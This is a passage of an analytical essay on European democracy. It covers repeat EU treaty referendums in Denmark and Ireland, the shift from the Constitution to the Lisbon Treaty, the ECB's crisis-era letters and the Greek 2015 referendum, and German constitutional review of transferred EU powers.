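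After the vote, 6 becomes the new fallback, and nothing higher can pass because it would take her further from 4. Then a crisis strikes, and refusing the next proposal would break up the common system and take everyone to 0 instead of leaving things at 6. She now accepts up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is.

| If voters refuse, the result is | The most the median voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
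| 6 | 6, so nothing further passes |
| 0, after a crisis | 8 |

She voted Yes twice and ended up four points from what she wants, twice as far as when she started. If someone else could have put 4 on the ballot, it would have beaten both 6 and 8.

Real treaties differ from the model in two ways. Every government must agree to the text, so the most reluctant one can stop the others from proposing 10. Governments also misjudge their voters, and they lost five referendums on European treaties. The proposer in the model never loses because it knows exactly what the median voter will accept.

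The model is most useful for explaining how governments can reverse a defeat. Suppose they propose 7 when the fallback is 2, and voters reject it. The governments can come back with 6, or they can keep 7 and persuade voters that another rejection would lead to 1. Both plans work, the second because the median voter accepts up to 7 when the fallback is 1. But only the first brings the result closer to what she wants, and nobody can tell from the vote count which plan the governments used.

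A treaty can even specify what happens if a country rejects it. The fiscal compact of 2012, which tightened rules on national budgets, needed ratification by only twelve euro countries, so Irish voters could not stop it. A country that refused it would also lose access to new loans from the euro's permanent rescue fund. Ireland was relying on rescue loans at the time, and 60.3% voted Yes.

### Why voters changed their minds

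According to *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan, 2015), governments used both methods in all three repeat votes. Atikcan interviewed 38 Danish and Irish campaigners from both sides. Before the first votes, the Yes campaigns expected to win and offered little beyond slogans such as "Good for Ireland, Good for Europe". Their opponents tied the treaties to issues people already worried about, including abortion, neutrality and the prospect of German police on Danish streets.

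Before the second votes, governments obtained assurances on those subjects, which left No campaigners without their best arguments. Some had told voters that Ireland could get a better deal, and now it had one. The Yes side then argued that a second No would have more serious consequences. Irish campaigners learned this method from Denmark and invited Danish politicians to explain it.

In 1992 the Danish No campaign told voters that rejecting Maastricht would not affect their membership. In 1993 Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, foreign minister during the first vote, argued that a second No would mean leaving the Community. The treaties did not let the other members expel Denmark, although they could have tried to go ahead with a new treaty of their own. Irish voters in 2009, during a banking crisis, saw posters that read "Ruin versus Recovery". An organiser of the second Nice campaign admitted to "an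 element of threat, but the threat was real".

Campaigners may overrate the tactics they saw or used, so surveys are a useful check. In the surveys Atikcan cites, about a quarter of people who had voted No to Lisbon in 2008 switched to Yes, while 87% of Yes voters voted Yes again. People who knew about the guarantees on tax and the commissioner were more likely to vote Yes, even after allowing for party, knowledge and general attitudes to the Union. So were people who expected a Yes to ease Ireland's economic problems. That expectation and a favourable view of membership were the two main factors. These results fit the idea that both methods worked, though people who already leaned towards Yes may have been readier to believe both messages.

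The political scientist Sara Hobolt, whose work Atikcan builds on, compared the Maastricht and Nice votes and found that Denmark and Ireland reversed their decisions for different reasons. In Denmark, the second campaign changed what people thought the vote was about by stressing the consequences of rejecting the treaty. In Ireland, the amount of information mattered more. When No voters in 2001 were asked for their reasons, 39% cited a lack of information, the most common answer, while 16% mentioned sovereignty and 12% mentioned neutrality and military issues.

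The vote totals for Nice support her account. The number of No votes barely changed, from 529,478 in 2001 to 534,887 in 2002, while the number of Yes votes doubled from 453,461 to 906,317. Former abstainers supplied 58% of the swing. Neutrality also mattered less in the second vote. In 2001, people who wanted to limit Irish neutrality were 29 percentage points more likely to vote Yes than people who wanted to strengthen it, but in 2002 the gap was only 15 points.

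A rival theory is that voters use European referendums to punish their own government. This may explain some votes, but it explains the Irish reversals poorly, because the governments were less popular when voters approved the treaties than when voters first rejected them.

### Whether governments asked until they got a Yes

Critics say that voters had to keep voting until they gave the right answer. Their best evidence is that no government suggested a second French vote after the Yes to Maastricht in September 1992, although only 51.0% had voted in favour. Danish voters had rejected the treaty by a similar margin.

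Defenders can fairly reply that the concessions were real, though this is much truer of the Danish opt-outs than of the Seville declarations. They can also point out that turnout rose in every repeat vote, and that Yes won more votes each time than No had in the first vote. This defence is strong for the second Nice vote, because only 18.5% of the electorate had voted No the first time, but weaker for Denmark, where 83% had already voted.

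The second campaigns were not entirely even-handed either. Before the second Nice vote, the Irish government stopped an official commission from setting out the arguments for and against. Between the two Lisbon votes, it closed the National Forum on Europe, which had run public debates around the country.

A further defence of holding a second vote is that one electorate would otherwise bind all the others. In 2008 about 860,000 Irish people held up a treaty meant for almost 500 million. But all the governments had accepted the unanimity rule, and an Irish No left the others with the treaties they already had. I think this defence justifies asking the Irish to reconsider, particularly with a new offer, but not telling them that they would lose their membership if they refused again.

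Governments accepted other refusals:

| Country and date | Proposal | Share voting No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 25 September 1972 | Joining the Communities | 53.5% | 79% |
| Norway, 28 November 1994 | Joining the Union | 52.2% | 89% |
| Denmark, 28 September 2000 | Adopting the euro | 53.2% | 87.6% |
| Sweden, 14 September 2003 | Adopting the euro | 55.9% | 82.6% |
| Iceland, 29 August 2026 | Resuming talks on joining | 52.8% | 82.5% |

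None of these votes stopped existing members from doing what they wanted. Norway did vote twice, but the votes were 22 years apart and the second concerned a different union. Governments pressed for another vote when a No blocked everyone else, not whenever they disliked a result. A refusal was therefore most likely to stand where it mattered least to other countries.

Even these refusals had limits. Norway follows much of the Union's single-market law under a separate agreement, without a vote in the Council, and Denmark keeps its krone at a nearly fixed rate to the euro. Sweden's refusal has been more complete. When it joined the Union, it promised to adopt the euro, but it has avoided doing so by staying out of the exchange-rate system it would have to enter first.

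Iceland held its referendum unusually early in the process, on whether to hold membership talks. Joining would have required a second referendum, according to NPR's *Icelanders vote 'no' to talks aimed at joining the EU* (2026), so Icelanders could have voted Yes in August just to see what terms they would get. Many worried about control over fishing and how much influence a country of 400,000 people would have. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, had argued that membership would change little because Iceland already followed 75% of the Union's rules. According to Simsek (2026), in *Iceland government respects EU referendum 'No' vote, prime minister says*, she promised that the issue would not return under her government, though Iceland has never formally withdrawn its 2009 application.

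### From the Constitution to Lisbon

Nobody asked French and Dutch voters to vote again on the Constitution. A Danish Social Democrat told Atikcan that a No vote is the country's problem if the country is small, but the Union's problem if it is big. The French senator Hubert Haenel gave his colleagues a different explanation in *Rapport d'information sur le Traité de Lisbonne* (2007). He argued that a repeat vote was unrealistic because two countries had refused by large margins on high turnouts. Seven more had suspended ratification, and at least one of them would probably have refused too.

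Haenel contrasted this with Maastricht. He said every other member had ratified that treaty before the Danes voted again, but Britain and Germany had not yet finished ratifying it. His main point still holds, because after 2005 the opposition came from more than one country.

The governments instead wrote a new treaty. Haenel, whose party wanted to ratify it, concedes that it generally keeps the content of the Constitution in a completely different form. The main differences are these:

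| Subject | Constitution (2004) | Lisbon (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One text replacing the existing treaties | Amendments to the existing treaties |
| Names | A "minister for foreign affairs"; European "laws" | A "high representative"; "regulations" and "directives" |
| Flag, anthem and motto | In the text | Left out |
| Primacy of Union law | In an article | In an attached declaration |
| Charter of rights | Printed in full | Equal legal force through a cross-reference, with a special protocol for Britain and Poland |
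| Competition | "Free and undistorted" competition among the Union's aims | Removed from the aims but protected in a protocol |
| New majority rule in the Council | From 2009 | From 2014, with the old rule available until 2017 |
| National parliaments | A third could make the Commission reconsider a proposal | A majority could also make the Council and Parliament vote on dropping it |
| Police and criminal justice | More majority lawmaking | The same, with wider opt-outs for Britain and Ireland |

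Both texts created a long-term president for the European Council, gave the Parliament more power over laws and the budget, and allowed a state to leave. These were the largest changes to how the Union works, and they hardly changed from one text to the other.

Some of the edits addressed voters' objections. France asked for the change on competition after opponents of the Constitution had attacked the original wording, and the Dutch won a protocol on public services. Haenel expected the effect of both to depend on how the Commission and the Court of Justice applied them. Lisbon also states that a future treaty may reduce the Union's powers as well as increase them.

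Supporters of Lisbon object to the claim that it kept 90% of the Constitution. Dauvergne (2025) replies that humans and apes share 99% of their genes and are still different animals. This is a fair warning about percentages, but his examples are mostly symbols and wording. He also wrongly says that the Charter survives only as a mention in a declaration, when an article of the treaty gives it full legal force. Lisbon could satisfy a French voter who disliked the Constitution for its title and flag, but not one who disliked majority voting on criminal justice, which it kept.

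### What Giscard d'Estaing wrote

Critics of the Lisbon Treaty often quote Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who chaired the convention that drafted the Constitution. He wrote in Le Monde in June 2007 that public opinion would be "led to adopt, without knowing it, the proposals that we dare not present" directly, which sounds like a confession when read out of context.

In context, Giscard's remark is a warning. EU Referendum's *So what else is new* (2007), a post on a blog hostile to the Union, translates more of the passage. Giscard was describing a plan to camouflage the Constitution's innovations by splitting them into several texts for parliaments to approve separately. He wanted governments that agreed on a shorter treaty to say so openly. The quotation site Quotewise prints an English version of the sentences that are usually left out. In them, he calls this approach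 of "divide and ratify" "clearly unacceptable" and says it would confirm people's belief that lawyers and diplomats were building Europe behind their backs. Quotewise is a weak source, but the longer passage on the blog supports the same reading.

His later remarks are more useful to the critics. In *The EU Treaty is the same as the Constitution* (2007), written in October for The Independent, he called the difference between the two texts "one of approach, rather than content". Agence Europe (2007) reported that in July he had welcomed the survival of most of the substance but complained to a European Parliament committee that citizens would find the new treaty "impossible to understand". He therefore confirmed that most of the content survived, but he never admitted to planning a deception. The governments used one treaty instead of several, and sent it to their parliaments in a form that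 few voters could understand.

### Votes that never took place

Ten countries had planned referendums on the European Constitution. Spain and Luxembourg voted Yes, France and the Netherlands voted No, and the other six cancelled theirs. In *From Referendum Euphoria to Referendum Phobia* (2008), Seeger records that every member except Ireland then chose to ratify the Lisbon Treaty through parliament alone.

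Ratifying the Lisbon Treaty through parliament had some democratic backing in France, since Nicolas Sarkozy had said during his winning 2007 presidential campaign that he would send a simplified treaty there. But a presidential election covers many issues at once, and his main opponent had promised a referendum. People who wanted Sarkozy's tax policy and a vote on Europe could not choose both. The French case therefore seems to me a stronger ground for complaint than the Irish ones, since Irish voters could at least reject Lisbon a second time.

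Referendums on adopting the euro are even rarer. Denmark and Sweden are the only EU members to have held one, and voters in both countries rejected the currency. Every country that uses the euro adopted it without a separate referendum.

The latest case is Bulgaria, whose president, Rumen Radev, proposed a referendum in May 2025 on whether to introduce the euro in 2026. The speaker of parliament, Natalia Kiselova, refused to put the proposal to the deputies. According to JURIST's *Bulgaria National Assembly rejects proposal of referendum*, one of her reasons was that Bulgaria had committed to monetary union when it joined the European Union. In July, the Union approved Bulgaria's entry to the euro.

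In November the Constitutional Court ruled that the speaker had no right to decide alone (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgarian Constitutional Court again denies request to hold euro referendum*). Parliament rejected the referendum proposal on 3 December by 135 votes to 81, with three abstentions. Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. Three weeks later the court dismissed a challenge by 51 deputies to parliament's refusal (Constitutional Court of Bulgaria, 2026).

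The accession commitment is a serious argument, because a state that signs a treaty should expect to keep it. But Sweden made the same commitment, held a referendum anyway and respected the No vote. Bulgaria joined the Union without a referendum, so its voters never decided directly whether to make the commitment or carry it out.

The delay mattered because in May 2025 Bulgaria did not yet have permission to join the euro, and a No vote would have kept it out. By December, shops had been showing prices in both currencies for months, and there was no time left to hold a referendum before the changeover.

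## Eurozone crisis rule and national democratic choices

The countries that use the euro share a central bank, but each raises its own taxes and borrows separately. The Maastricht Treaty barred the European Central Bank (ECB) from lending directly to governments and established that no member would be liable for another's debts. When investors stopped lending to Greece in 2010, and then to Ireland and Portugal, nobody had a duty to rescue them, so those who chose to help could set the terms.

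### A currency without a treasury

A government that borrows in its own currency can, as a last resort, have its central bank create money to pay its debts. Investors may lose something to inflation, but they know they will be paid. A eurozone government can't do this, so fear of default can help cause one. Suppose a country owes a sum equal to its annual output and pays 3% interest. If nervous lenders demand 7%, its interest bill will rise from 3% of output to 7% as it refinances old loans, making default more likely. The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe made this argument in *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011).

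A country's banks depend on the ECB even more directly. Banks borrow from the central bank against collateral such as government bonds. If they run short of good collateral, their national central bank can offer emergency liquidity assistance, but the ECB's Governing Council can restrict it by a two-thirds vote. If the ECB threatens to stop this lending, a government whose banks rely on it may have only days to respond.

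*Monetary Union, Fiscal Crisis and the Preemption of Democracy* (Scharpf 2011) argues that the euro also helped to create the crisis. The ECB sets one interest rate for every member. If that rate is 3% and Irish prices rise by 4% a year, Irish borrowers repay less in real terms than they borrowed, which encourages them to borrow more. The Irish government could no longer raise interest rates to discourage this borrowing. Scharpf thinks reckless public borrowing explains only part of the Greek crisis and none of the Irish or Spanish ones, in which private debt came first and public deficits followed.

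On its *Irish letters* page, the ECB accepts that real interest rates in Ireland were well below the eurozone average for years. It still holds Irish policy-makers responsible, because they supervised the banks and could have restrained lending by other means. Both explanations can be true. The single eurozone interest rate made a property boom likely, and the Irish authorities did little to contain it.

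### How the rescues worked

Greece received its first rescue loans in May 2010. Officials from the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble, negotiated the terms and checked whether Greece kept to them. People called this group the troika. Under a system known as conditionality, the lenders released each instalment only if the government had made the policy changes it had promised.

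The conditions became more detailed with each quarterly review. Scharpf notes that in November 2010 Greece promised a "comprehensive reform of the health care system". By February 2011 the commitment included targets for the price of generic medicines and rules on how social security funds should pay doctors.

Governments then built more permanent arrangements:

| Arrangement | Agreed | How it works |
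|---|---|---|
| European Financial Stability Facility | 2010 | A temporary fund that borrowed against guarantees from eurozone states and lent to members in difficulty |
| Reverse qualified majority voting | 2011 | A penalty proposed by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it |
| European Stability Mechanism (ESM) | 2012 | A permanent fund, owned by eurozone states, that can lend up to €500 billion on conditions |
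| Fiscal Compact | 2012 | A treaty that commits states to put a rule requiring nearly balanced budgets into national law |

Under the ordinary rule, a government facing a fine for its deficit could escape if enough others joined it to form a blocking minority, but under reverse voting it needs a qualified majority on its side. If governments split evenly, the fine fails under the ordinary rule but stands under reverse voting. Scharpf observed that the Commission proposed this change through ordinary legislation, without suggesting that it might need a treaty amendment.

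### Letters to Dublin and Rome

In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed its banks' debts for two years. Many of the guaranteed bonds fell due in September 2010, and the banks couldn't find private lenders to replace the money. By November the ECB and the national central banks had lent them about €140 billion, roughly 85% of Ireland's annual output and a quarter of all ECB lending.

The Irish Times' *The Trichet-Lenihan letters* prints the correspondence between Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, and Brian Lenihan, the Irish finance minister. On 15 October 2010 Trichet warned that Ireland should not take the funding for granted. On Friday 19 November he wrote that the Governing Council would authorise more emergency liquidity only if the government promised in writing to do four things:

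1. ask the other eurozone governments for financial support;
2. agree spending cuts, economic reforms and bank restructuring with the Commission, the IMF and the ECB;
3. provide the capital that Irish banks needed, partly from its own cash reserves;
4. guarantee repayment of the emergency loans.

Trichet wanted an answer before markets opened the next week. On Sunday Lenihan replied that the government had decided that day to seek outside support, a decision he described as "informed by your recent communications". Ireland received €67.5 billion in loans, according to Fox News' *Secret letter documents how European Central Bank ultimatum tipped Ireland into 2010*.

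The ECB did not publish Trichet's letter of 19 November until 2014. The ECB argues that Ireland had already lost the confidence of investors, and that central banks may lend only to solvent banks with adequate collateral. This is a good answer to the claim that it forced a healthy country into a rescue, and Lenihan's reply shows that officials in Dublin were already preparing a programme. But the ECB asked for a voice in Irish economic policy as well as a guarantee, and a central bank worried about repayment could have asked for the guarantee alone. Its best defence is that a guarantee from a nearly bankrupt state was worth little without outside loans, which the other governments would not have made unconditionally.

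Irish voters removed the government in February 2011, and the largest party, Fianna Fáil, lost nearly three-quarters of its seats. The new coalition reversed a cut in the minimum wage and obtained a lower interest rate on the loans, but it carried out most of the loan programme its predecessor had signed. The election changed policy much less than the scale of the defeat would suggest.

Italy had no rescue loans when Trichet wrote to its prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, on 5 August 2011. Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy and Trichet's chosen successor, also signed the letter. In it, the ECB (2011) asked for large-scale privatisation of local public services, firm-level wage bargaining, and a review of the rules on hiring and firing. It also asked for a balanced budget in 2013, a year earlier than Italy planned, and suggested cutting public-sector pay if necessary. It even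 recommended that Berlusconi's cabinet act by decree and that parliament ratify the decrees by the end of September.

The signatories did not mention buying Italian bonds, which would reduce the government's borrowing costs. Two days later the ECB announced that it would "actively implement" its bond-buying programme. The BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reports that the bank always denied any link between the purchases and demands for austerity. That denial is hard to accept because in its announcement the ECB (2011) first welcomed new reforms in Italy and Spain, then said it would act "on the basis of the above assessments".

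Still, the ECB could not dictate Italian law. Parliament passed an austerity package in September, but it only partly adopted some of the requested changes to pay and pensions and omitted others. When an Italian newspaper published the letter at the end of that month, opposition parties said Berlusconi had put the country under ECB "trusteeship".

### The referendum that Greece cancelled

On 31 October 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on the second rescue that eurozone leaders had agreed the week before. The rescue was worth €130 billion, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ's *EU ultimatum to Greece* (2011). The journalists Hope and Spiegel reported that the announcement stunned other European governments.

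The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, summoned Papandreou to Cannes on 2 November. They said Greece would not receive the next €8 billion until after the vote. Global Voices' *Greece* (2011) reports that they also wanted the question to be whether Greece should stay in the euro.

The choice of question mattered because many Greeks disliked the rescue terms but wanted to keep the euro. In a poll by Kapa Research a few days earlier, about 60% viewed the new agreement negatively, while more than 70% wanted to stay in the euro. Papandreou might well have lost a vote on the terms but won one on euro membership. Sarkozy and Merkel could argue that asking about membership was more honest, since Greece might have to leave if it rejected the terms, but whether it had to leave depended partly on what they and the ECB did next.

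Several of Papandreou's ministers opposed the referendum, and he dropped it on 3 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *Greek debt crisis* (2011) reported. He had argued that a vote would be unnecessary if the opposition supported the rescue, according to RNZ (2011). He resigned the following week. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB who had never stood for election, became prime minister, leading a three-party coalition.

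Berlusconi resigned on 12 November, four days after a budget vote showed that he had lost his majority. The Italian president replaced him with Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, who formed a cabinet without party politicians.

Both new governments won confidence votes in elected parliaments by large majorities, though some critics called these changes coups. Parliamentary systems often change prime ministers between elections. The better criticism is that voters had no say over two governments whose main task was to carry out unusually painful policies. At the next elections, voters punished the parties involved. PASOK, Papandreou's party, fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 13% in May 2012, and Monti's alliance won only about a tenth of the vote in 2013.

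### Greece in 2015

Alexis Tsipras's left-wing party, Syriza, won the Greek election of January 2015 after promising to end austerity and keep the euro, a combination many Greeks wanted. In February, Tsipras accepted a four-month extension of the existing rescue programme while Greece and its lenders negotiated a replacement. They still had no agreement in late June, when Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms and the other eurozone governments refused a further extension.

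Greeks were already withdrawing their savings, and the banks depended on emergency liquidity to pay them. On 28 June the ECB kept the limit on that assistance at its level of two days earlier (ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015)). The ECB left in place the money it had already provided but would not raise the total, as DW's *ECB maintains funding for Greek banks* (2015) explains. The government closed the banks the next day and limited withdrawals from cash machines to €60 a day.

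The ECB had no neutral option. If it had raised the limit on emergency lending to Greek banks, it would have lent more against collateral whose value depended on a government about to miss a payment to the IMF. By holding the limit, it ensured that Greeks voted with their banks shut. After the No vote, it kept the limit again and adjusted the discount it applied to the banks' collateral (ECB, *ELA to Greek banks maintained*, 2015).

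| Vote in 2015 | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Election, 25 January | Syriza 36.3%, 149 of 300 seats | about 64% |
| Referendum on the lenders' terms, 5 July | 61.3% No | 62.5% |
| Election, 20 September | Syriza 35.5%, 145 of 300 seats | about 57% |

Two days after the referendum, Tsipras promised the other leaders a new loan request that would accept "strict policy conditionality", according to the statement from the Euro Summit of 7 July. The terms they announced after an all-night meeting the following weekend were in some respects tougher than the ones voters had rejected. As the Euro Summit (2015) set them out, Greece had to:

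- pass tax and pension laws within three days, before negotiations on a loan could even start;
- agree all draft laws in relevant areas with the lenders before showing them to the public or parliament;
- move state assets into a fund intended to raise €50 billion;
- revisit most laws passed since February that went against its earlier commitments.

The leaders ruled out cutting the face value of the debt but offered to consider longer repayment periods. They noted that Greek banks could not reopen without a quick decision. On 15 July the Greek parliament approved the first measures by 229 votes to 64. Tsipras needed opposition votes because 32 Syriza deputies voted against him.

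Tsipras resigned in August, called an election and won it. Former Syriza deputies who still opposed the programme formed a new party, Popular Unity, which was open to leaving the euro. It won 2.9% of the vote and no seats. Although the party had only a month to campaign, its result is good evidence that few Greeks were willing to accept the consequences of rejecting the programme. The election is weaker evidence that they approved of the programme, because New Democracy, the main alternative to Tsipras, had also voted for it.

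### Whether monetary union pre-empted democracy

Scharpf had argued in 2011 that choices like these left voters with little to decide. Monetary union had already ended national control of interest rates and exchange rates, and the rescues then put taxes, public spending and labour law under outside control too. He compared a rescued government to a company in "receivership", whose creditors supervise its decisions.

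He did not think a government with its own currency would have escaped hardship. If Greece had defaulted and devalued, imports would have become more expensive for everybody at once, and Greek politicians could then have argued over how to share the losses. Inside the euro, the government had to lower costs by cutting wages and pensions one law at a time. Voters could see who lost from each law and knew that foreigners had asked for it.

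Scharpf grants that democracies can choose painful policies. Margaret Thatcher imposed harsh policies in Britain after 1979, but her party had developed them itself and won an election on them. He thinks voters can accept sacrifices only if politicians have real alternatives to argue about. In his terms, the rescues lacked output legitimacy because unemployment was rising, and input legitimacy because another government would have had to adopt much the same policies.

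He correctly predicted that Greece would need a severe restructuring of its debt, and private lenders took large losses in 2012. But he was too gloomy about Ireland, which left its programme in December 2013 and grew quickly afterwards.

One objection is that the euro took away less freedom than Scharpf suggests. He himself says that capital flight forced France to abandon an expansion of public spending in the early 1980s, when it still had the franc. Investors can punish any government that borrows from them. But they do not care how a government reassures them, so a French government in 1983 could decide for itself whose budget to cut. The troika, by contrast, negotiated even the pricing of medicines.

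Defenders of the rescues also point out that the lending governments answered to their own voters. A Greek referendum could reject an offer, but it couldn't oblige Slovaks or Germans to make a better one. In October 2011 the Slovak government lost a confidence vote over the enlargement of the rescue fund. Many Slovaks saw no reason to guarantee the debts of Greeks, who were richer. In August 2015 the German parliament had to approve the third Greek programme, and 113 of its members voted against it.

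This is a strong reply on the loans themselves, since a lender may refuse a loan or ask how the borrower plans to repay it. But the lenders also had their own interests at stake, because, as Scharpf notes, default would have brought heavy losses for banks in their countries. The rescues protected those banks as well. The reply also doesn't apply to the ECB, since no parliament in a creditor country voted on Trichet's letters.

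Majone's defence of independent central banks does not cover the letters either. Spitz (2023), in *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy*, explains that Majone reserves decisions about who gains and who loses for elected bodies. Decisions on public-sector pay and dismissal rules clearly belong in that group. So does the decision whether to impose losses on senior bondholders of the failed Anglo Irish Bank, which the ECB opposed in 2011. The ECB puts the possible saving at €3–4 billion and argues that the danger to other banks outweighed it. It may have been right, but the cost fell on Irish taxpayers.

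### Rule by emergency and rule by numbers

The political theorist Jonathan White focuses more on how leaders justified the policies than on their content. In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) he describes emergency rule as a pattern in which authorities break with normal procedures and say that an exceptional threat leaves them no choice. Many national constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and when it ends, but in the eurozone nobody held the power to declare one. Heads of government, finance ministers and central bankers improvised together, often in informal meetings, and citizens could not tell whom to hold responsible. Some of these arrangements also outlived the crisis. For example, a permanent rescue fund replaced the temporary one.

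A defender can answer that the threat was real and that slower procedures might have let banks collapse. National parliaments also ratified the treaty that set up the ESM, so governments returned to normal procedures. But those parliaments voted in the middle of a crisis, when refusal might have made it worse. White's criticism still holds in a weaker form, because governments could have said in advance who may take emergency measures and when they would lapse, and put the lasting arrangements to parliaments after the panic had passed.

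In *Europe's Crisis of Legitimacy* (2020), Schmidt, who developed the idea of throughput legitimacy, argues that from 2010 leaders were "governing by rules and ruling by numbers". They enforced deficit and debt targets in countries with very different problems, and the results were poor. Officials later began to interpret the budget rules more flexibly. This helped the economy but made the procedure less honest, because they hid the change and continued to insist that they were applying the rules as before.

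Fixed numerical rules should protect weak states from favouritism towards strong ones, but they have done this badly. The Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said in 2016 that France had received leeway on its deficit "because it is France". That summer Spain and Portugal also escaped fines for missing their targets, even though reverse voting was supposed to make such penalties nearly automatic.

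### Whether rescues reduced satisfaction with democracy

If Scharpf is right, citizens of rescued countries should have become less satisfied with their democracies, and by more than the recession alone would explain. Klaus Armingeon and Kai Guthmann tested this in *Democracy in Crisis?* (2014), using Eurobarometer surveys from 26 member states between 2007 and 2011. They measured support for national democracy by people's satisfaction with how it worked and their trust in the national parliament. Support fell most where the economy had deteriorated, and intervention by international lenders was associated with a further fall. Rubén Ruiz-Rufino and Sonia Alonso found a similar result in *Democracy without Choice* (2017), which they attribute to a perception that governments could no longer choose their own economic policy.

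The two causes are hard to separate because lenders intervened only where the economy was already in serious trouble, and the five eurozone countries that took rescue loans are a small sample. Spain never had a full troika programme, only a loan for its banks in 2012, yet satisfaction with democracy collapsed there too. This suggests that unemployment alone can cause much of the decline. But the comparison is imperfect because Trichet also sent Spain's government a letter in August 2011, and within weeks the two main parties had written a budget rule into the constitution without a referendum.

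Researchers have also asked whether the damage lasted. A 2019 article by Dominik Schraff and Frank Schimmelfennig gives the two possibilities in its title as "detachment or resilience". Turnout in Greece fell from 71% in 2009 to 57% in September 2015, after voters had tried an election and a referendum and still ended up with another programme. But in Ireland it rose from 67% in 2007 to 70% in 2011. The rise of Syriza, which had won less than 5% in 2009, can support either view. Greeks who were angry at the old parties turned to Syriza instead of giving up on elections, but many stayed at home once it had signed the programme.

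### The recovery fund

Governments handled the next large shock, the pandemic, differently. In July 2020 they agreed to distribute €390 billion of the €750 billion recovery fund as grants. Every member state had to approve the borrowing decision under its own constitutional rules, so any one of them could have blocked it. In Finland, parliament's constitutional committee insisted on a two-thirds majority, which the government obtained in May 2021 by 134 votes to 57.

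The money still came with conditions. Each government wrote a plan of reforms and investments, the Council approved it, and the Commission checked progress before each payment. Italy, which was due to receive the largest amount, again had a prime minister from outside party politics, Mario Draghi, who had co-signed the letter of 2011. His plan included reforms to competition law and the courts.

Italy had a much better fallback than Ireland in 2010 or Greece in 2015. The ECB had been buying Italian bonds since the start of the pandemic without asking for reforms in return, so a government that disliked the Commission's conditions could have turned down the money and kept its banks open. The 2021 approvals also bind people who had no part in them, because the Union will be repaying the debt until 2058.

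## Who decides where transferred powers end

The European Central Bank could buy government bonds only if the member states had given it that power. Under the rule of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*), the Union may act "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it", and every other power stays with the states.

Article 5 does not say who decides how far a conferred power reaches. The treaties use broad phrases such as "monetary policy", and the Court of Justice has recognised implied powers, which EUR-Lex's *Implied powers* describes as unstated powers that derive from the powers or aims stated in the treaties. If a club lets its treasurer spend money only on necessary repairs but gives him the final say on which repairs are necessary, the members are relying on his restraint. Lawyers call the power to set the limits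 of one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, German for "competence over competence".

Formally, the Union cannot decide where its own powers end, because the treaties change only if every member agrees. But the Court of Justice, a Union institution, has the last word on what the treaties mean, and a broad reading can have the same effect as an amendment. In 2000, for example, it applied a directive on equal treatment to the German army, which barred women from armed posts. Several governments had argued that defence remained a national matter, and German politicians accused the Court of exceeding its powers.

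In *Competence Confusions*, the legal scholar Spieker (2025) argues that Article 5 limits the Union's lawmakers and executive but not how the Court interprets the law. He thinks the Court must still behave like a court, using recognised methods of interpretation and not rewriting the treaties. He may well be right about Article 5, but somebody still has to check whether the Court has done this.

### Germany's conditions

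Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has claimed a share in deciding where transferred powers end since 1974. A German trading company had forfeited a deposit of about 17,000 marks because it did not export all the maize its licence covered, and the Court of Justice had upheld the Community rules on deposits. In its *Order of 29 May 1974*, the German court held that it could check such rules against the rights in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, "as long as" (*solange*) the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. It found that the deposit rules violated none of the rights in the Basic Law.

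The judges claimed the power to forbid German courts and officials to apply Community law, but not the power to strike it down.

Twelve years later, an importer of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan brought a similar complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* reversed the condition. The German judges would no longer review Community law against German constitutional rights as long as the Court of Justice generally gave equivalent protection. The Community still lacked the catalogue of rights the German court had demanded in 1974, but the Court of Justice had developed stronger protection in its own rulings. The German court's 1974 warning probably encouraged this, but it cannot fully explain it, because the 1974 order already described the Court of Justice's rulings as favourable to rights.

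The Maastricht Treaty moved the dispute from rights to powers. The Federal Constitutional Court (1993) approved the treaty but held that the German parliament, the Bundestag, could not give the Union a blanket authorisation. If European institutions later developed the treaty beyond what the Bundestag had approved, their acts would not bind Germany and German officials could not apply them. The complainants feared that the Community would become a political union with unforeseen powers, but the judges called this unfounded because any new power would need the approval of national parliaments. This addresses the concern about unapproved transfers of power, but parliaments could still approve every transfer without ever deciding how much power to transfer in total.

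### The Lisbon judgment

The Federal Constitutional Court came closer to judging the transferred powers as a whole in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). It observed that the Union had come to resemble a federal state in some fields, but still took decisions much as an international organisation does. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, argues in *Defending sovereign statehood against transforming the Union into a state* (2009) that the ruling makes sense only in light of the previous twenty years, during which the Union had changed through interpretation and everyday practice as well as through new treaties.

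The court allowed Germany to ratify Lisbon, but named matters on which a democratic state must keep enough room to decide for itself:

- criminal law;
- the use of force by the police and the military;
- basic decisions on taxes and public spending;
- social policy;
- schools, the media and relations with religious communities.

The judges said that the state did not have to keep any fixed set of powers, but that any transfer in the listed fields had to be interpreted narrowly. They chose these fields because they shape people's daily lives or depend on a shared language and history. That choice is open to question, since interest rates affect daily life at least as much as broadcasting rules do. Yet the list omits monetary policy, perhaps because Germany had already given it up.

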